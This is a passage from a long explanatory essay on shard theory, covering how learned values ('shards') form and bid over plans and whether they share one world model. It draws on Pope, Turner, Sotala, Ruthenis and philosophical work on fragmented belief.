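# Shard theory: whether competing values share one world model, and how they bid over plans

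## How shard theory explains a value

Shard theory is an account of how learning produces values in people and in artificial neural networks. It holds that a person's values are a large collection of learned influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard grew out of a particular kind of rewarding experience and influences decisions mainly in similar situations. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues set out the idea in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July 2022.

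Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. They began with how people acquire values because humans were their one example of a general intelligence that develops human-compatible values. When Pope discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host, Daniel Filan, introduced it as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

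### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start by assuming that the brain learns most of its detailed circuits from scratch. The cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perceiving and planning, starts life with more or less random local wiring. Genes may fix the large-scale layout and how fast each region learns, but they do not specify the circuits that later recognise a dog or weigh a promise. The argument is roughly that a genome has no obvious way to attach a fear to the concept of death, because that concept will probably not form at a predictable place in a given brain.

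Critics contest this assumption. Twin studies find that political attitudes and many other values are partly heritable, which critics took as evidence that genes shape values more directly than the theory allows. Turner replied that a value can be heritable without being hard-wired. Genes could alter how a brain region learns, or how its neurons first connect, and the resulting differences in learning would produce differences in values. The reply seems fair, but it also makes the assumption hard to refute with twin data alone.

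The brain also predicts its own inputs and learns from its errors. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the data itself. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision before turning to look. This learning produces a world model, the part of a mind that represents how things are and predicts what would follow from an action. Udell includes prediction in the theory because he thinks rewards come too rarely to train a capable mind by themselves.

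Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Reward here means a signal from circuits that the genes do specify, most of them beneath the cortex. Sugar on the tongue can set one off. The signal triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the work, gives a social example. A person sees a friend smile, a reward circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

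Credit assignment of this kind may be very crude. Udell imagines a rule that strengthens every computation from the last thirty seconds except those that were already running just before. Such a rule would strengthen a stray twitch along with the useful reach for a sweet. But the twitch does not reliably lead to sweets, so later rewards mostly do not strengthen it further, and at worst it survives as a tic. Udell concedes that this picture does not explain why people seem to get better with age at working out which of their past choices were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment. A fixed rule below the cortex should not improve as a person grows wiser.

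A reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, whether they aim at reward, at something else, or at nothing, so nothing in this process makes the learner want reward.

### The baby and the apple juice

Pope and Turner illustrate what these ingredients produce with the example of a baby and a pouch of apple juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random. One day she happens to grab a pouch and bring it to her mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the circuits that were active just before, including some that responded to the look of the pouch and some that moved her arm. After enough repetitions, she reflexively grabs a juice pouch when it is in front of her, though at this stage she has no plan and hardly a goal.

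Meanwhile, prediction has been building her world model, which comes to represent the pouch as staying put when she looks away. Suppose the juice is now behind her. No pouch is in view to trigger her grabbing reflex, but her world model still contains one. If she happens to turn round, sees the pouch and drinks, credit assignment can strengthen a new connection, from "juice behind me" to turning. This step is central to the theory because the baby's behaviour now depends on juice as she models it, rather than on a pattern of colour in her visual field. Pope and Turner expect most values to form like this, around things in the learner's world model, and only a few to form around bare sensations or the reward itself.

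Later she can carry out several steps in a row, such as crawling to the next room, reaching up to the table and pulling the pouch down. The planner is the process that proposes, extends and revises such plans, and the world model predicts where each step would lead. When the world model predicts juice, the circuits that earlier juice strengthened become active and make the plan more likely to go ahead. Pope and Turner call this push a bid. A bid can be less direct than a vote. If recalling the taste of juice has tended to lead to plans that got juice, then recalling it at the right moment is a learned way of bidding. There is no reason to expect a trick that has never led to juice, because it has not been reinforced.

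By this time juice is only one of several things that have brought the baby rewards, and she has also learned to seek out adults and play with toys. If the juice is in one room and a familiar adult is in another, crawling a little way towards each in turn gets her neither. She will probably dither between the two, but to reach either she needs a coherent plan, so her planning must integrate several influences that pull in different directions. Pope and Turner say that it does this "somehow". They find it useful to describe the integration as bidding, but they give no rule for how the bids add up.

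The juice-shard is the set of influences that steer the baby towards juice, from the early grabbing reflex to the push behind the three-step plan. They count as one shard because similar rewards produced them. Shard theory defines a shard as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A single component, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it", is a subshard. A shard's context is the input it receives from the rest of the mind at a given moment, which determines whether it activates and how strongly. This input includes thoughts and memories as well as sights, so an adult can activate a juice-shard by remembering what is in the fridge.

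Subshards can also chain. In Udell's version of the story, the treat is a lollipop, and the baby already reaches for bright red discs. If crying happens to bring a lollipop into view, the next taste of sugar strengthens the crying along with the reaching, and the growing shard now responds to a wider range of situations.

### Why a pull towards a doughnut counts as a value

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. Someone who has resolved to eat less sugar walks past a box of doughnuts at work and feels drawn to take one. Under this definition, the desire for the doughnut and the concern with health are both values, since both are learned influences that a situation activates and that make some plans more likely than others. Most people would call only the concern with health a value and would call the desire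 a temptation.

The broad definition follows from what the theory is meant to explain. Credit assignment strengthened the pull towards doughnuts in the same way as everything else it strengthened, and it didn't mark any of these influences as the person's real values. The difference people feel between a craving and a principle can still be real. It might depend on which influences are also active when a person thinks about how to live, since a doughnut-shard tends to be inactive then. A sceptic could answer that this changes the subject, and that a value is precisely what survives such thinking. But the broad definition is surely more useful for predicting what someone will do in front of the box of doughnuts.

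In shard theory, a value is a different type of thing from a utility function. A utility function *U(w)* assigns a number to every possible outcome *w*, and an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The agent's surroundings change what it can achieve and what it believes, but not how it ranks outcomes. If it prefers juice to toys in one room, it does so in every room. A shard is closer to a function *b(c, p)*, which takes a context *c* and a candidate plan *p* and returns a push for or against the plan. In many contexts the push is zero. People tend to care more about a friend who is in the room than about one who is out of sight, as one would expect if most of the rewards that built the caring came in the friend's presence.

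Defining each outcome to include its context would let us keep the single ranking, but the ranking would then predict nothing, because it could fit any behaviour. For example, "a doughnut eaten after seeing the box" and "a doughnut fetched from across town" would become separate entries.

### Utility maximisers and subagents

On AXRP, Filan contrasted an agent that coherently optimises a utility function with a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. The coherent optimiser is the standard idealisation in economics and in much writing about advanced AI, and shard theory differs from it most clearly in how it treats inconsistency. A maximiser that switches back and forth between two goals without learning anything new has made an error, but the same behaviour in a collection of shards needs no special explanation, because a change of context changes which shards are active.

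Not everyone in the programme sees a sharp break here. Udell argues that shards are what a utility function looks like in a trained agent with limited resources. A brain can't hold a full ranking of possible worlds, so it uses a few shards, each of which roughly represents one term of the function. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the person would behave roughly like a maximiser of some blend of their values. On this reading, people are inconsistent in familiar ways because their shards negotiate imperfectly.

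Shard theory can also be compared with models that divide the mind into subagents, which are parts with their own goals and possibly their own beliefs and planning. Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents. They estimate that most shards optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat. A typical shard carries out strategies that worked before and does no searching of its own. Pope and Turner doubt that even the most advanced shards have private world models.

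Large shards are harder to distinguish from subagents. Udell expects them to become clever enough to scheme against one another, and he models them as players in a negotiation game. Some subagent models also assume less agency than the name suggests. Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of essays on multi-agent models of mind, pointed out that his subagents, like shards, could be inactive most of the time, and that some were just habits. Whether the parts have their own beliefs therefore probably distinguishes shard theory from subagent models better than the word "agent" does.

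### A research programme without a settled definition

Udell called shard theory a research programme and thought that, on priors, it would probably not pan out. In a December 2022 appraisal, Lawrence Chan found that the theory still had no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for identifying shards from a description of an agent, and no specific claims about what form bids take or how much weight each shard has. Two months earlier, Garrett Baker (2022) had similarly complained in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* that any given explanation was difficult to prove wrong because there was no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts. By January 2023, Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, was treating the theory as a set of related claims to judge one at a time. Turner conceded that it may have been a mistake to call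 it a theory at that stage, but he thought it did make informal predictions.

Since then, at least one work, Jacob Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), has proposed a definition that a programmer could use. Each round of reinforcement learning changes a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each change is a long vector. Drori suggests training a sparse autoencoder on many of these vectors. This is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. Two changes count as similar if they draw on the same direction, and Drori defines a shard as one of these directions.

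The proposal defines "similar reinforcement events" exactly, which the original wording does not. Drori calls his choices somewhat arbitrary and offers the scheme as something for others to try. It might fail because storing the updates takes a great deal of memory, the autoencoder could be too large to train, or the updates may not break down into a few directions each. He sets humans aside as more complicated. Even a successful run would leave open whether the directions it found behave like the juice-shard, activating in the right contexts and favouring the right plans. Drori's definition is a candidate, and the term remains unsettled. In January 2026, the *Shard Theory* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, still defined shards only in words, as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour.

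The theory quickly became popular on the forum, but it also drew the complaint that little of it was new. One commenter on the main essay granted that most of its claims were true, or nearly so, but said that almost none of the true ones were original. The commenter traced them to work on multi-agent minds and on predictive processing, which treats the brain as predicting its inputs. To the commenter, the new claims seemed confused, including the one about what genes cannot specify, and the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. Sotala's essays partly support the complaint about originality, since they had already described subsystems that send competing bids to a selection mechanism. Turner responded to a related charge, that the theory only restates the common view of neural networks as bundles of heuristics. He said he had always taken that view to mean a set of shallow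 statistical tricks, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking heuristics gradually add up to intelligence.

In *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) found that shard theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, learning in which a cue comes to trigger a response. But the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local than the juice example suggests.

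The story also leaves three questions open. The first is whether shards share their beliefs. Udell noted that they could all use the same feature detectors, and so share one world model, or could have some detectors of their own, and so have separate world models. The second is how bids combine, since knowing the bids for and against a plan is not enough to determine what the baby does next. The third is whether one shard can get its preferred plan chosen by misleading the others, as when a person who wants a doughnut comes up with a respectable reason for eating it. That would seem harder if every shard uses the same predictions.

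## The view that all shards use one world model

Pope and Turner think that a person's shards share one world model. They express this view in the "Shards are not full subagents" appendix to their main essay, mostly by denying the alternative. They say that most shards have no world model or mental workspace of their own, though sophisticated shards may use the shared world model when evaluating a plan.

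A reader asked whether this meant only that shards share some of the world model's parameters, or that even a complicated shard with a long horizon, such as one for making money on the stock market, would fall short of being an agent. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards lack "private world-models which they can query in relative isolation" from the rest. He had mainly wanted to stop readers from imagining a crowd of homunculi, or little people in the head. He added that he felt relatively ignorant about how advanced shards behave, and that he could tell interesting stories about them but didn't have the evidence to know whether they were right.

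That admission matters because Turner knew least about shards like the stock-market one. Denying that shards have beliefs is interesting only for shards of that kind, since nobody would expect a grabbing reflex to have beliefs.

Others treated the question as closer to settled. In his appraisal, Chan described most shards as attaching to concepts inside a "(unitary)" world model. He called it uncontroversial that a capable agent learns a world model, which seems right, but he gave no separate argument that it learns only one. He also warned that he was outside the research group and had probably misstated some of its beliefs. Another summary on the forum described the world model more cautiously, as "presumably" common to all the shards in a brain.

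Turner's 2022 comment still seems to be his most direct statement on private world models. In October 2024, he judged shard theory broadly correct but said that he and Pope never got far into its more interesting aspects, because explaining the first intuitions took more work than they had expected. His restatement began with a network's intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Influences on decisions specialise according to these abstractions and together produce the behaviour. This means all shards rest on one set of abstractions, but it doesn't settle whether an advanced shard could also have some of its own. In a later exchange about AI systems that seek power, Turner again rejected homunculi, saying that subshards are pieces of an algorithm and that the broader agent is what wants things.

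### Why one model might be enough

The main reason to expect a single world model is how the brain trains it. On AXRP, Pope said that most of the cognition in a person or a neural network comes from learning to predict, and that a little reinforcement learning then directs it. Suppose the baby expects a pouch behind her, turns and finds nothing. Her prediction was wrong whether she turned for juice, for a toy or by accident, and correcting it improves the model she uses to seek both juice and toys. If the juice-shard had its own world model, that model would need a training signal too. Rewards are probably too rare to train it much. Prediction errors from juice-related occasions would be more common, but the separate model would mostly learn things from them that the shared model had already learned from those occasions and many others.

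Reward may shape the world model as well as the shards. Pope also discussed a method from the AI company Anthropic that mixes human preferences into a language model's training from the start, instead of adding them at the end. He thought this brought AI training closer to the brain, where reward circuits supervise thinking throughout life. If reward is present throughout learning, it can presumably influence which things the world model represents in detail. A baby who often gets juice might learn to tell juice pouches apart much better than curtains. She would still have one world model, but it would be more detailed in some areas than in others.

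Reusing a circuit also takes fewer connections than learning it twice. Suppose that *n* shards need to recognise pouches, that a circuit for recognising them takes *k* connections, and that linking a shard to an existing circuit takes *l* connections. Learning the circuit separately for each shard takes *nk* connections, while sharing one circuit takes *k + nl*. In an invented example with ten shards, a circuit of 1,000 connections and links of 20, separate learning takes 10,000 connections and sharing takes 1,200. Sharing takes fewer connections whenever *l* is less than *k(n − 1)/n*, or *k*/2 for two shards.

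Reuse probably saves even more in learning time. A few rewards could connect "juice behind me" to turning round, because the concept had already been learned through prediction. Learning the concept from juice rewards alone would take far longer and might not work at all.

One commenter compared the theory to a Go-playing network in which an encoder turns the board into features. One part of the network uses those features to choose moves, and another uses them to estimate how good the position is. In this comparison, shard theory replaces the single estimate with many shards that all use the same encoder. Sharing avoids duplicate circuits, but training that adapts a circuit to one use can make it worse at another, so a second copy may then be worthwhile. Avoiding duplication is also a better reason to expect shards to share detectors than to expect them to share conclusions, since two shards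 could recognise the same pouch and still be connected to different memories of it.

A further reason comes from what shards are made of. Turner describes an imaginary candy-shard with three of its subshards:

- If the visual concept of candy is active at the centre of view, grab the object that activated it.
- If hunger is high, blood sugar is low and the plan so far makes candy obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal.
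- If someone says "candy" and hunger is moderate, salivate.

These rules contain almost no information about candy. They refer to a concept in the world model, and the second also uses the planner. Turner says that if one replaced candy with flowers throughout, the person would probably eat flowers when hungry. Simple rules can produce complicated behaviour because the model they refer to is complicated. Similarly, in the example of the friend's smile from CHAI's summary, the decision to meet a friend already involves the concept of that friend, so a shard that grows from this decision doesn't need to learn who the friend is.

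If every shard had its own beliefs, goals and planning, each would be like a little person in the head, and explaining a person's choices in terms of shards would leave the shards' own choices unexplained. One critic thought shard theory had this problem anyway, because it begins with crude heuristics and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents. The critic said this leaves the same mystery, on a smaller scale, of how heuristics turn into an agent. Denying that shards have private world models partly answers the objection, since it leaves each shard with much less to do.

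The argument seems strong against full agents inside the head, but weaker against small private stores of information. A phone's spelling checker has its own dictionary, and nobody thinks it is an agent. A shard could likewise have a few memories that no other shard can use, without planning or reasoning about anything, so shards could still differ modestly in their beliefs.

### What "shared" could mean

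Shards could share a world model in at least four senses, and the evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

Shards could share the same stored features, so that the same detectors for pouches, adults and "behind me" feed every shard that needs them. Pope and Turner's view implies this for most shards, because they expect values to form around things in the learner's world model. The baby's earliest grabbing reflex is a partial exception, because it responds to little more than the look of the pouch.

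Sharing a world model could mean that every shard has access to the same facts, so that anything the baby knows can affect any of her shards. Pope and Turner do not assert this, and their definition of context suggests otherwise, since a shard responds only to the inputs that reach it. If a fact is stored with no active path to the juice-shard, it can't affect that shard's bid. So shards could share one store and still have unequal access to it. Sotala's objection, that different emotional states bring up different memories, is strongest against this sense of sharing.

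**The same forecast at one moment.** While the baby considers a plan, every active shard could be responding to the same prediction of its results. Pope and Turner's description of bidding suggests this, since the juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice "according to the world model". Turner also once sketched a planning agent in code. The agent uses its world model to predict what a plan would lead to, then passes the prediction to a shard that favours diamonds. Turner said that the sketch left a lot out, but it is decent evidence of how he pictured a shard using the model. It has only one shard, so it doesn't show whether two shards would receive the same prediction.

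In his comment, Turner guesses that no shard has a private store. The words "relative isolation" leave some room for interpretation. A set of memories that mostly serves the juice-shard would not count as private if other shards could also reach it.

Some of these possibilities are difficult to distinguish by behaviour alone. If shards share a forecast, *F(p)*, of what plan *p* would lead to, the juice-shard's and adult-shard's bids both depend on it. If the juice-shard has a private world model, its bid depends on its own forecast, *F*<sub>J</sub>*(p)*. If that private forecast is just the part of the common one that concerns juice, a juice-shard that never receives information about adults will bid exactly like one that receives it and doesn't respond to it. The two views predict different bids only when the private forecast contradicts the common one or lacks something that would have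 changed the bid.

Suppose a baby learns, while playing with toys, that the lid of a certain box lifts off. Later she watches someone put a juice pouch in the box. If her juice-shard can use what she learned from the toys, she should lift the lid on her first attempt. If it relies on a store built only from juice-related occasions, she should have to learn about the lid again. Immediate success would be fairly good evidence that the fact was available to both the toy-shard and the juice-shard. Failure would be less informative, because she might know about the lid and not think of it.

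### One forecast, opposite bids

In Pope and Turner's account, inner conflict does not require separate beliefs. When part of someone wants to go to a party and part wants to stay at home, the two parts may seem to disagree about how the evening would go, but they can conflict even if their predictions are the same.

Suppose the baby is facing a friendly adult and has the juice behind her. Her world model predicts that if she turns round, she will see the juice but no longer see the adult, and that if she stays put, she will keep seeing the adult but not the juice. Both shards receive these same predictions. The juice-shard responds to the predicted juice and bids for turning, while the adult-shard responds to the predicted loss of the adult and bids against it.

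More information wouldn't resolve this conflict. Even if the baby were certain that the juice is there and that the adult will be out of sight, the two bids would still point in opposite directions. More information could help if the shards had different beliefs. For example, someone might have taken the juice away, and the common model might have been updated while a private store belonging to the juice-shard had not. One look behind her could then correct the store and end the conflict. Whether a conflict persists after the baby gets good information is therefore a guide to whether it comes from different values or different beliefs, but only a rough one, because looking also changes the context and so may change which shards are active.

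A person's world model may predict that a doughnut at work will taste pleasant now and bring regret in an hour. The doughnut-shard responds to the predicted taste, and the health-shard responds to the predicted regret. On Pope and Turner's view, the doughnut-shard could have full access to the prediction of regret and not respond to it, even though from outside it appears to lack that prediction.

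Even a shard that seems to plot against another may need no beliefs of its own. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house. His world model represents his own mind as well as the outside world, and it predicts that going there will make him angry. The shards that care about his wife respond to this prediction by bidding against the trip. The angry shard doesn't bid for it, because nothing in his present context activates it. This difference in activation can explain the shards' unequal influence without any difference in belief.

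This removes one reason for thinking that shards don't share their beliefs, since conflict between them would look much the same either way, but it doesn't show that they do.

A shared forecast also doesn't have to be neutral. On AXRP, Pope said that people's values affect both which plans they prefer and which plans and outcomes come to mind in the first place. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out.

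Pope's other example is a plain prediction about how beetles will evolve. Experimenters keep groups of beetles and select against the groups that breed too fast. People tend to imagine that the beetles will nobly restrain their own breeding, which Pope says is wrong. What people find appropriate has influenced what they expect to happen.

If values affect the world model's forecasts, the model doesn't just supply facts for shards to react to. A bias in the shared forecast, such as excessive optimism, would mislead every shard that uses it, so sharing a model wouldn't by itself protect a person from self-deception.

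### Why most people don't want to wirehead

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward circuit directly, for instance through an electrode in the brain. If people ultimately want reward, we would expect them to want wireheading, because it would supply more reward than any ordinary pleasure. One commenter on shard theory pointed out that millions of people must know about wireheading, yet he had never heard of anyone doing it for fun. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the procedure requires brain surgery and few people have had the chance. But many people also find the idea unappealing when they imagine it as safe and free, and that reaction still needs explaining.

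In Pope and Turner's account, when someone considers having the electrode put in, their world model predicts a great deal of reward, followed by a life in which they do little except receive more of it. The model also predicts that they will drink less juice, so the juice-shard, which responds to predicted juice, bids against the plan. Shards concerned with friends or work bid against it too, because the model predicts less of those things as well. Few shards bid for the plan, since in most people few have formed around reward itself. The commenter added that childhood offers few opportunities to wirehead, so credit assignment has had little chance to build a shard that favours it.

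The explanation covers the decision not to start wireheading. Once someone had switched on the electrode, the reward would strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to it, and a wireheading-shard could form quickly. A person whose world model predicts this has a further reason to refuse, because the new shard would compete with their current shards.

The wireheading argument is compatible with private world models, so it can't be used to refute them. It requires only that the juice-shard respond to juice instead of reward and have access to a forecast that wireheading leads to less juice. The friendship-shard doesn't have to use the same forecast. If each shard had its own world model, one predicting less juice and the other fewer evenings with friends, both would still bid against the electrode.

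The wireheading example gives some support to the idea that shards have access to common facts. Hardly anyone has experienced wireheading, and people usually learn about it by reading or conversation. The juice-shard grew out of occasions when the person drank juice, none of which involved electrodes. To bid against the plan to wirehead, the shard needs access to something learned from a book, combined with ordinary knowledge about what people do when they are absorbed in a pleasure. A single world model easily explains this access. A private store would have to take in what the person read and hold a good deal of knowledge about human behaviour, so it would duplicate much of the common model.

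## The view that parts of the mind hold their own beliefs

Kaj Sotala doubted Turner's guess that no shard has a private world model. In a reply to Turner, he said it was plausible to assume by default that shards have "something like differing world models". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An emotional state brings back memories that match it. People remember bad things about their lives more easily when they are upset than when they are happy.
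2. Different emotional states also tend to activate different shards.
3. People choose between options by retrieving memories that bear on them, and these memories lie in physically separate networks.
4. Each network that favours or opposes an action is in effect a shard.
5. Each network is also a small model of the world.
6. In a sense, therefore, shards are separate world models.

The claim about choice comes from the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. They propose that someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each has tasted, how they felt afterwards, or their grandmother's apple pie. The neurons that add up this evidence can receive it only through a few channels, so the memory networks have to send it one at a time. They suggest this is why such choices take time.

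Sotala applied the idea to the baby. Her memory that licking the juice tasted sweet is a miniature world model, because it predicts what will happen if she licks it again. The memory is also at least an important part of her juice-shard. Another network holds her memories of adults teaching her to say "thank you". It represents what people expect when they hand her something, but nothing about the taste of juice.

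A mood might activate a shard and separately bring back matching memories, so the link between moods and shards doesn't show that shards have their own memories. A man who feels low may remember old failures and want to stay in bed, but the memories needn't belong to the shard that keeps him there. If he thinks about ringing a friend instead, the same memories may affect that plan too.

The argument also relies on a very loose notion of a world model. If one memory of a sweet taste counts, everyone has thousands of world models, and Turner never denied that people have separate memories. Sotala's networks aren't obviously private in Turner's sense, since they all send their evidence to the same neurons, and they probably overlap. When an adult hands the baby some juice, the baby presumably uses the same concept of the juice to drink it and to say "thank you".

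Turner's and Sotala's accounts still differ on what a shard contains. Turner's candy-shard only refers to a concept stored elsewhere, whereas Sotala treats the memory of the taste as part of the shard. If the baby lost every memory of how juice tastes but kept everything else, then on Turner's account she should keep reaching for pouches for a while, because the rule linking the sight of a pouch to reaching would survive. She would have lost much of the shard on Sotala's account.

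### Therapies that address parts of a person

Sotala also appealed to therapy and self-help techniques. In Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, the client attends to one "part" at a time, such as an anxious or critical one, and tries to find out what it feels and fears. Internal Double Crux is a self-help technique for working through a disagreement between two parts as if each were a person. Sotala said such methods seem to bring up something like private world models, or at least models that the parts don't completely share. He asked whether Turner thought these parts were something other than shards.

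Suppose a woman speaks for a part of her that expects her father to shout whenever she makes a mistake, although she knows that he died years ago. The part might have its own model of the world, in which he is still alive, or she might have a single model that includes his death, along with an old association between mistakes and shouting that his death did not weaken. In therapy she is also encouraged to speak as if the part were a person, and people can speak for characters whose beliefs they don't share. A novelist needs only one world model to write an argument between two people. Reports from therapy are therefore weak evidence about how the brain stores beliefs, even if the therapy works.

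Sotala's own multi-agent model of mind gave him another reason to expect separate beliefs. In that model, a selection mechanism chooses between the subagents' bids partly by how well each subagent has predicted events. Subagents can have different track records only if they sometimes make different predictions. Turner's account has no obvious place for such records.

But Sotala's essays also give a reason for caution about attributing beliefs and plans to parts. Anger often leads to harm, so a person may learn a rule that blocks anger by producing a feeling of confusion. The person may then seem to have a confused part that wants to keep the anger down, but reinforcement of the rule explains the behaviour without assuming that the part has beliefs or plans.

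### Sharing by degrees

Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, treats sharing as a matter of degree, because a shard can have some detectors in common with other shards and some that are not shared. To the extent that its detectors are not shared, the shard has its own ontology, or way of dividing the world into kinds of things. That ontology guides behaviour only once the shard is active.

For example, the baby's juice-shard might learn to tell a full pouch from a nearly empty one by how much the pouch sags. If no other shard could use this detector, it would help her choose between pouches when she wanted a drink, but not when she wanted something soft to squash.

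One could measure sharing by the overlap between two shards' detectors:

|*D*<sub>J</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>A</sub>| / |*D*<sub>J</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>A</sub>|

Here *D*<sub>J</sub> is the set of detectors the juice-shard uses and *D*<sub>A</sub> is the set the adult-shard uses. If the juice-shard uses 40 detectors and the adult-shard uses 50, with 30 in common, they use 60 in total and the overlap is one half. Udell proposes no such measure, and this one would miss part of what Sotala has in mind, since two shards with identical detectors could still draw on different memories. But because overlap can be partial, the question of whether shards share one world model may have no yes-or-no answer.

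### Knowledge that stays inside a shard

Thane Ruthenis thinks that the amount of sharing changes as a mind develops. In his account, a mind starts with simple heuristics that recommend certain actions in certain situations. At first, each heuristic learns only the piece of the environment it needs. One learns what cats look like and another learns what mice look like, with no common record of how animals look. But the presence of a cat affects how likely a mouse is to be nearby, so a mind that pools this information predicts better. Ruthenis concludes that learning moves the mind towards a common world model.

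This differs from Pope's account, in which most learning comes from prediction and a little reward then directs how it is used. The two accounts could describe adults in much the same way but differ about infants. If Ruthenis is right, a very young baby might know something about pouches that helps her get juice but that she can't yet use for anything else.

Ruthenis also thinks that pooling leaves out a good deal. In his example, someone resting at night in an unfamiliar part of a forest hears crunching nearby. A shard raises an alarm and bids for plans to look towards the noise and get ready to fight. The person suddenly feels alarmed, perhaps without knowing why. Most of the computation happens inside the shard, and no other part of the mind understands it.

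The person can recover some of this knowledge by reflecting on what happened. If an animal attacked soon after the sounds, they can conclude that such sounds are a warning and add this to their world model. They can then avoid camping beside a waterfall, because its noise would cover the sounds, and they can teach the rule to a child who hasn't learned it from experience. The original shard could do neither. At best, vividly imagining the scene might set off the alarm and lead the person to expect an attack, still without knowing why. In Ruthenis's account, a general-purpose planner recovers such knowledge.

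Turner asked what makes a world model "explicit", and how it would differ from one that merely has a connection from a circuit for "cat" to a circuit for "animal". Ruthenis answered that the main point is whether deliberate planning can use the knowledge, since a person can then apply it much more flexibly. He admitted that his definition was somewhat circular, and accepted that it counts only what is consciously accessible and consistently formatted as the world model.

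Part of the dispute is therefore about what "world model" means. Under Ruthenis's definition, information accessible only within a shard is not part of the world model, however much it represents about forests and animals. Someone who used the term more broadly could say the same mind has a shared world model and some private ones.

Turner also argued that learning would connect much of what Ruthenis treats as separate. Shards should reuse one another's circuits, and they should also become predictable to the rest of the mind if it learns to predict its own future states. Someone who always means to walk straight out of a grocery shop but keeps stopping to stare at the doughnuts will eventually expect to stop. Ruthenis replied that this is a separate process, which models a shard from its observed behaviour without revealing its inner workings. That seems right, but the rest of the mind can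 still learn quite a lot about a shard this way.

It is less clear that the night-time alarm involves a belief. Turner thought that heuristics reflect facts about past rewards without stating them. Ruthenis himself imagines someone who is almost certain that a forest has no predators, and who dismisses the alarm when it still goes off. The shard need not believe that a predator is nearby, just as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast doesn't believe that the house is on fire. The case for a belief would be stronger if the shard combined its information with other facts, for instance by favouring one escape route from a wolf and another from a snake.

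### Fragmented belief

Philosophers call a person's beliefs fragmented when the person can use stored information only for some tasks or in some states. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used his own beliefs about Princeton as an example. He once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These three beliefs can't all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees from parallel.

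Lewis said that he had never believed all three statements together. His beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and different fragments were active in different situations. One contained the belief about the street's direction, another the belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. On this view, a person believes a statement *p* when at least one of their fragments implies *p*. So someone can believe *p* and believe *q* without believing "*p* and *q*", if no single fragment implies both.

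In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, and some logicians wanted to weaken logic so that people with inconsistent beliefs would not be committed to believing everything. Lewis thought fragmentation made this unnecessary, because a person can use ordinary logic within each fragment as long as they don't combine premises from fragments that disagree. When Lewis's own fragments came together, his beliefs changed at once, and he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He had corrected both fragments rather than adopting one and rejecting the other.

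Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When someone asks Lewis the way north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. Egan argues that attributing to him a single set of beliefs that contains a contradiction wouldn't predict this behavior. Lewis acts sensibly on one consistent picture in some situations and on another in others, rather than like someone who thinks that Princeton has an impossible shape, if anyone could act that way. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of beliefs to an atlas from which a person selects maps to steer by.

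Fragmentation can also keep people from using information they have, even when their beliefs don't contradict each other. A friend of Egan's was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when making the decision.

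There may be a reason for such failures. According to Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Egan suggested in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation might be practically indispensable for creatures whose senses produce beliefs immediately and are sometimes wrong. If every new belief immediately affected all the others, one misperception could presumably distort many other beliefs before the creature noticed it. This would be a reason to keep new beliefs apart from old ones for a while, but it gives no particular reason to divide beliefs between a juice-shard and an adult-shard.

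### Access tables

Elga and Rayo compare human memory with a telephone book. An ordinary telephone book contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but finding out who has a given number could take days with the ordinary book and only seconds with the other. Their human example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. He can immediately say where she lives when someone mentions her name, but he can't answer when someone asks who lives in 23-H.

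Elga and Rayo use an access table, which lists situations that call for a choice and the information that a person can use in each. With this table, we can record that Jack is able to answer only one of the two questions. Saying that he believes she lives there would imply that he could answer both, and saying that he doesn't would imply that he could answer neither.

For a case closer to shard theory, suppose that an office worker has stored two facts: doughnuts taste good, and eating one before lunch makes him sleepy all afternoon. He wants to enjoy his food but cares more about staying awake. A small access table for him, with a column added for what he does, might look like this:

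| Situation | Information he can use | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| He passes an open box of doughnuts before lunch | Doughnuts taste good | He takes one |
| He plans what to eat next week | Doughnuts taste good and make him sleepy | He leaves them out |
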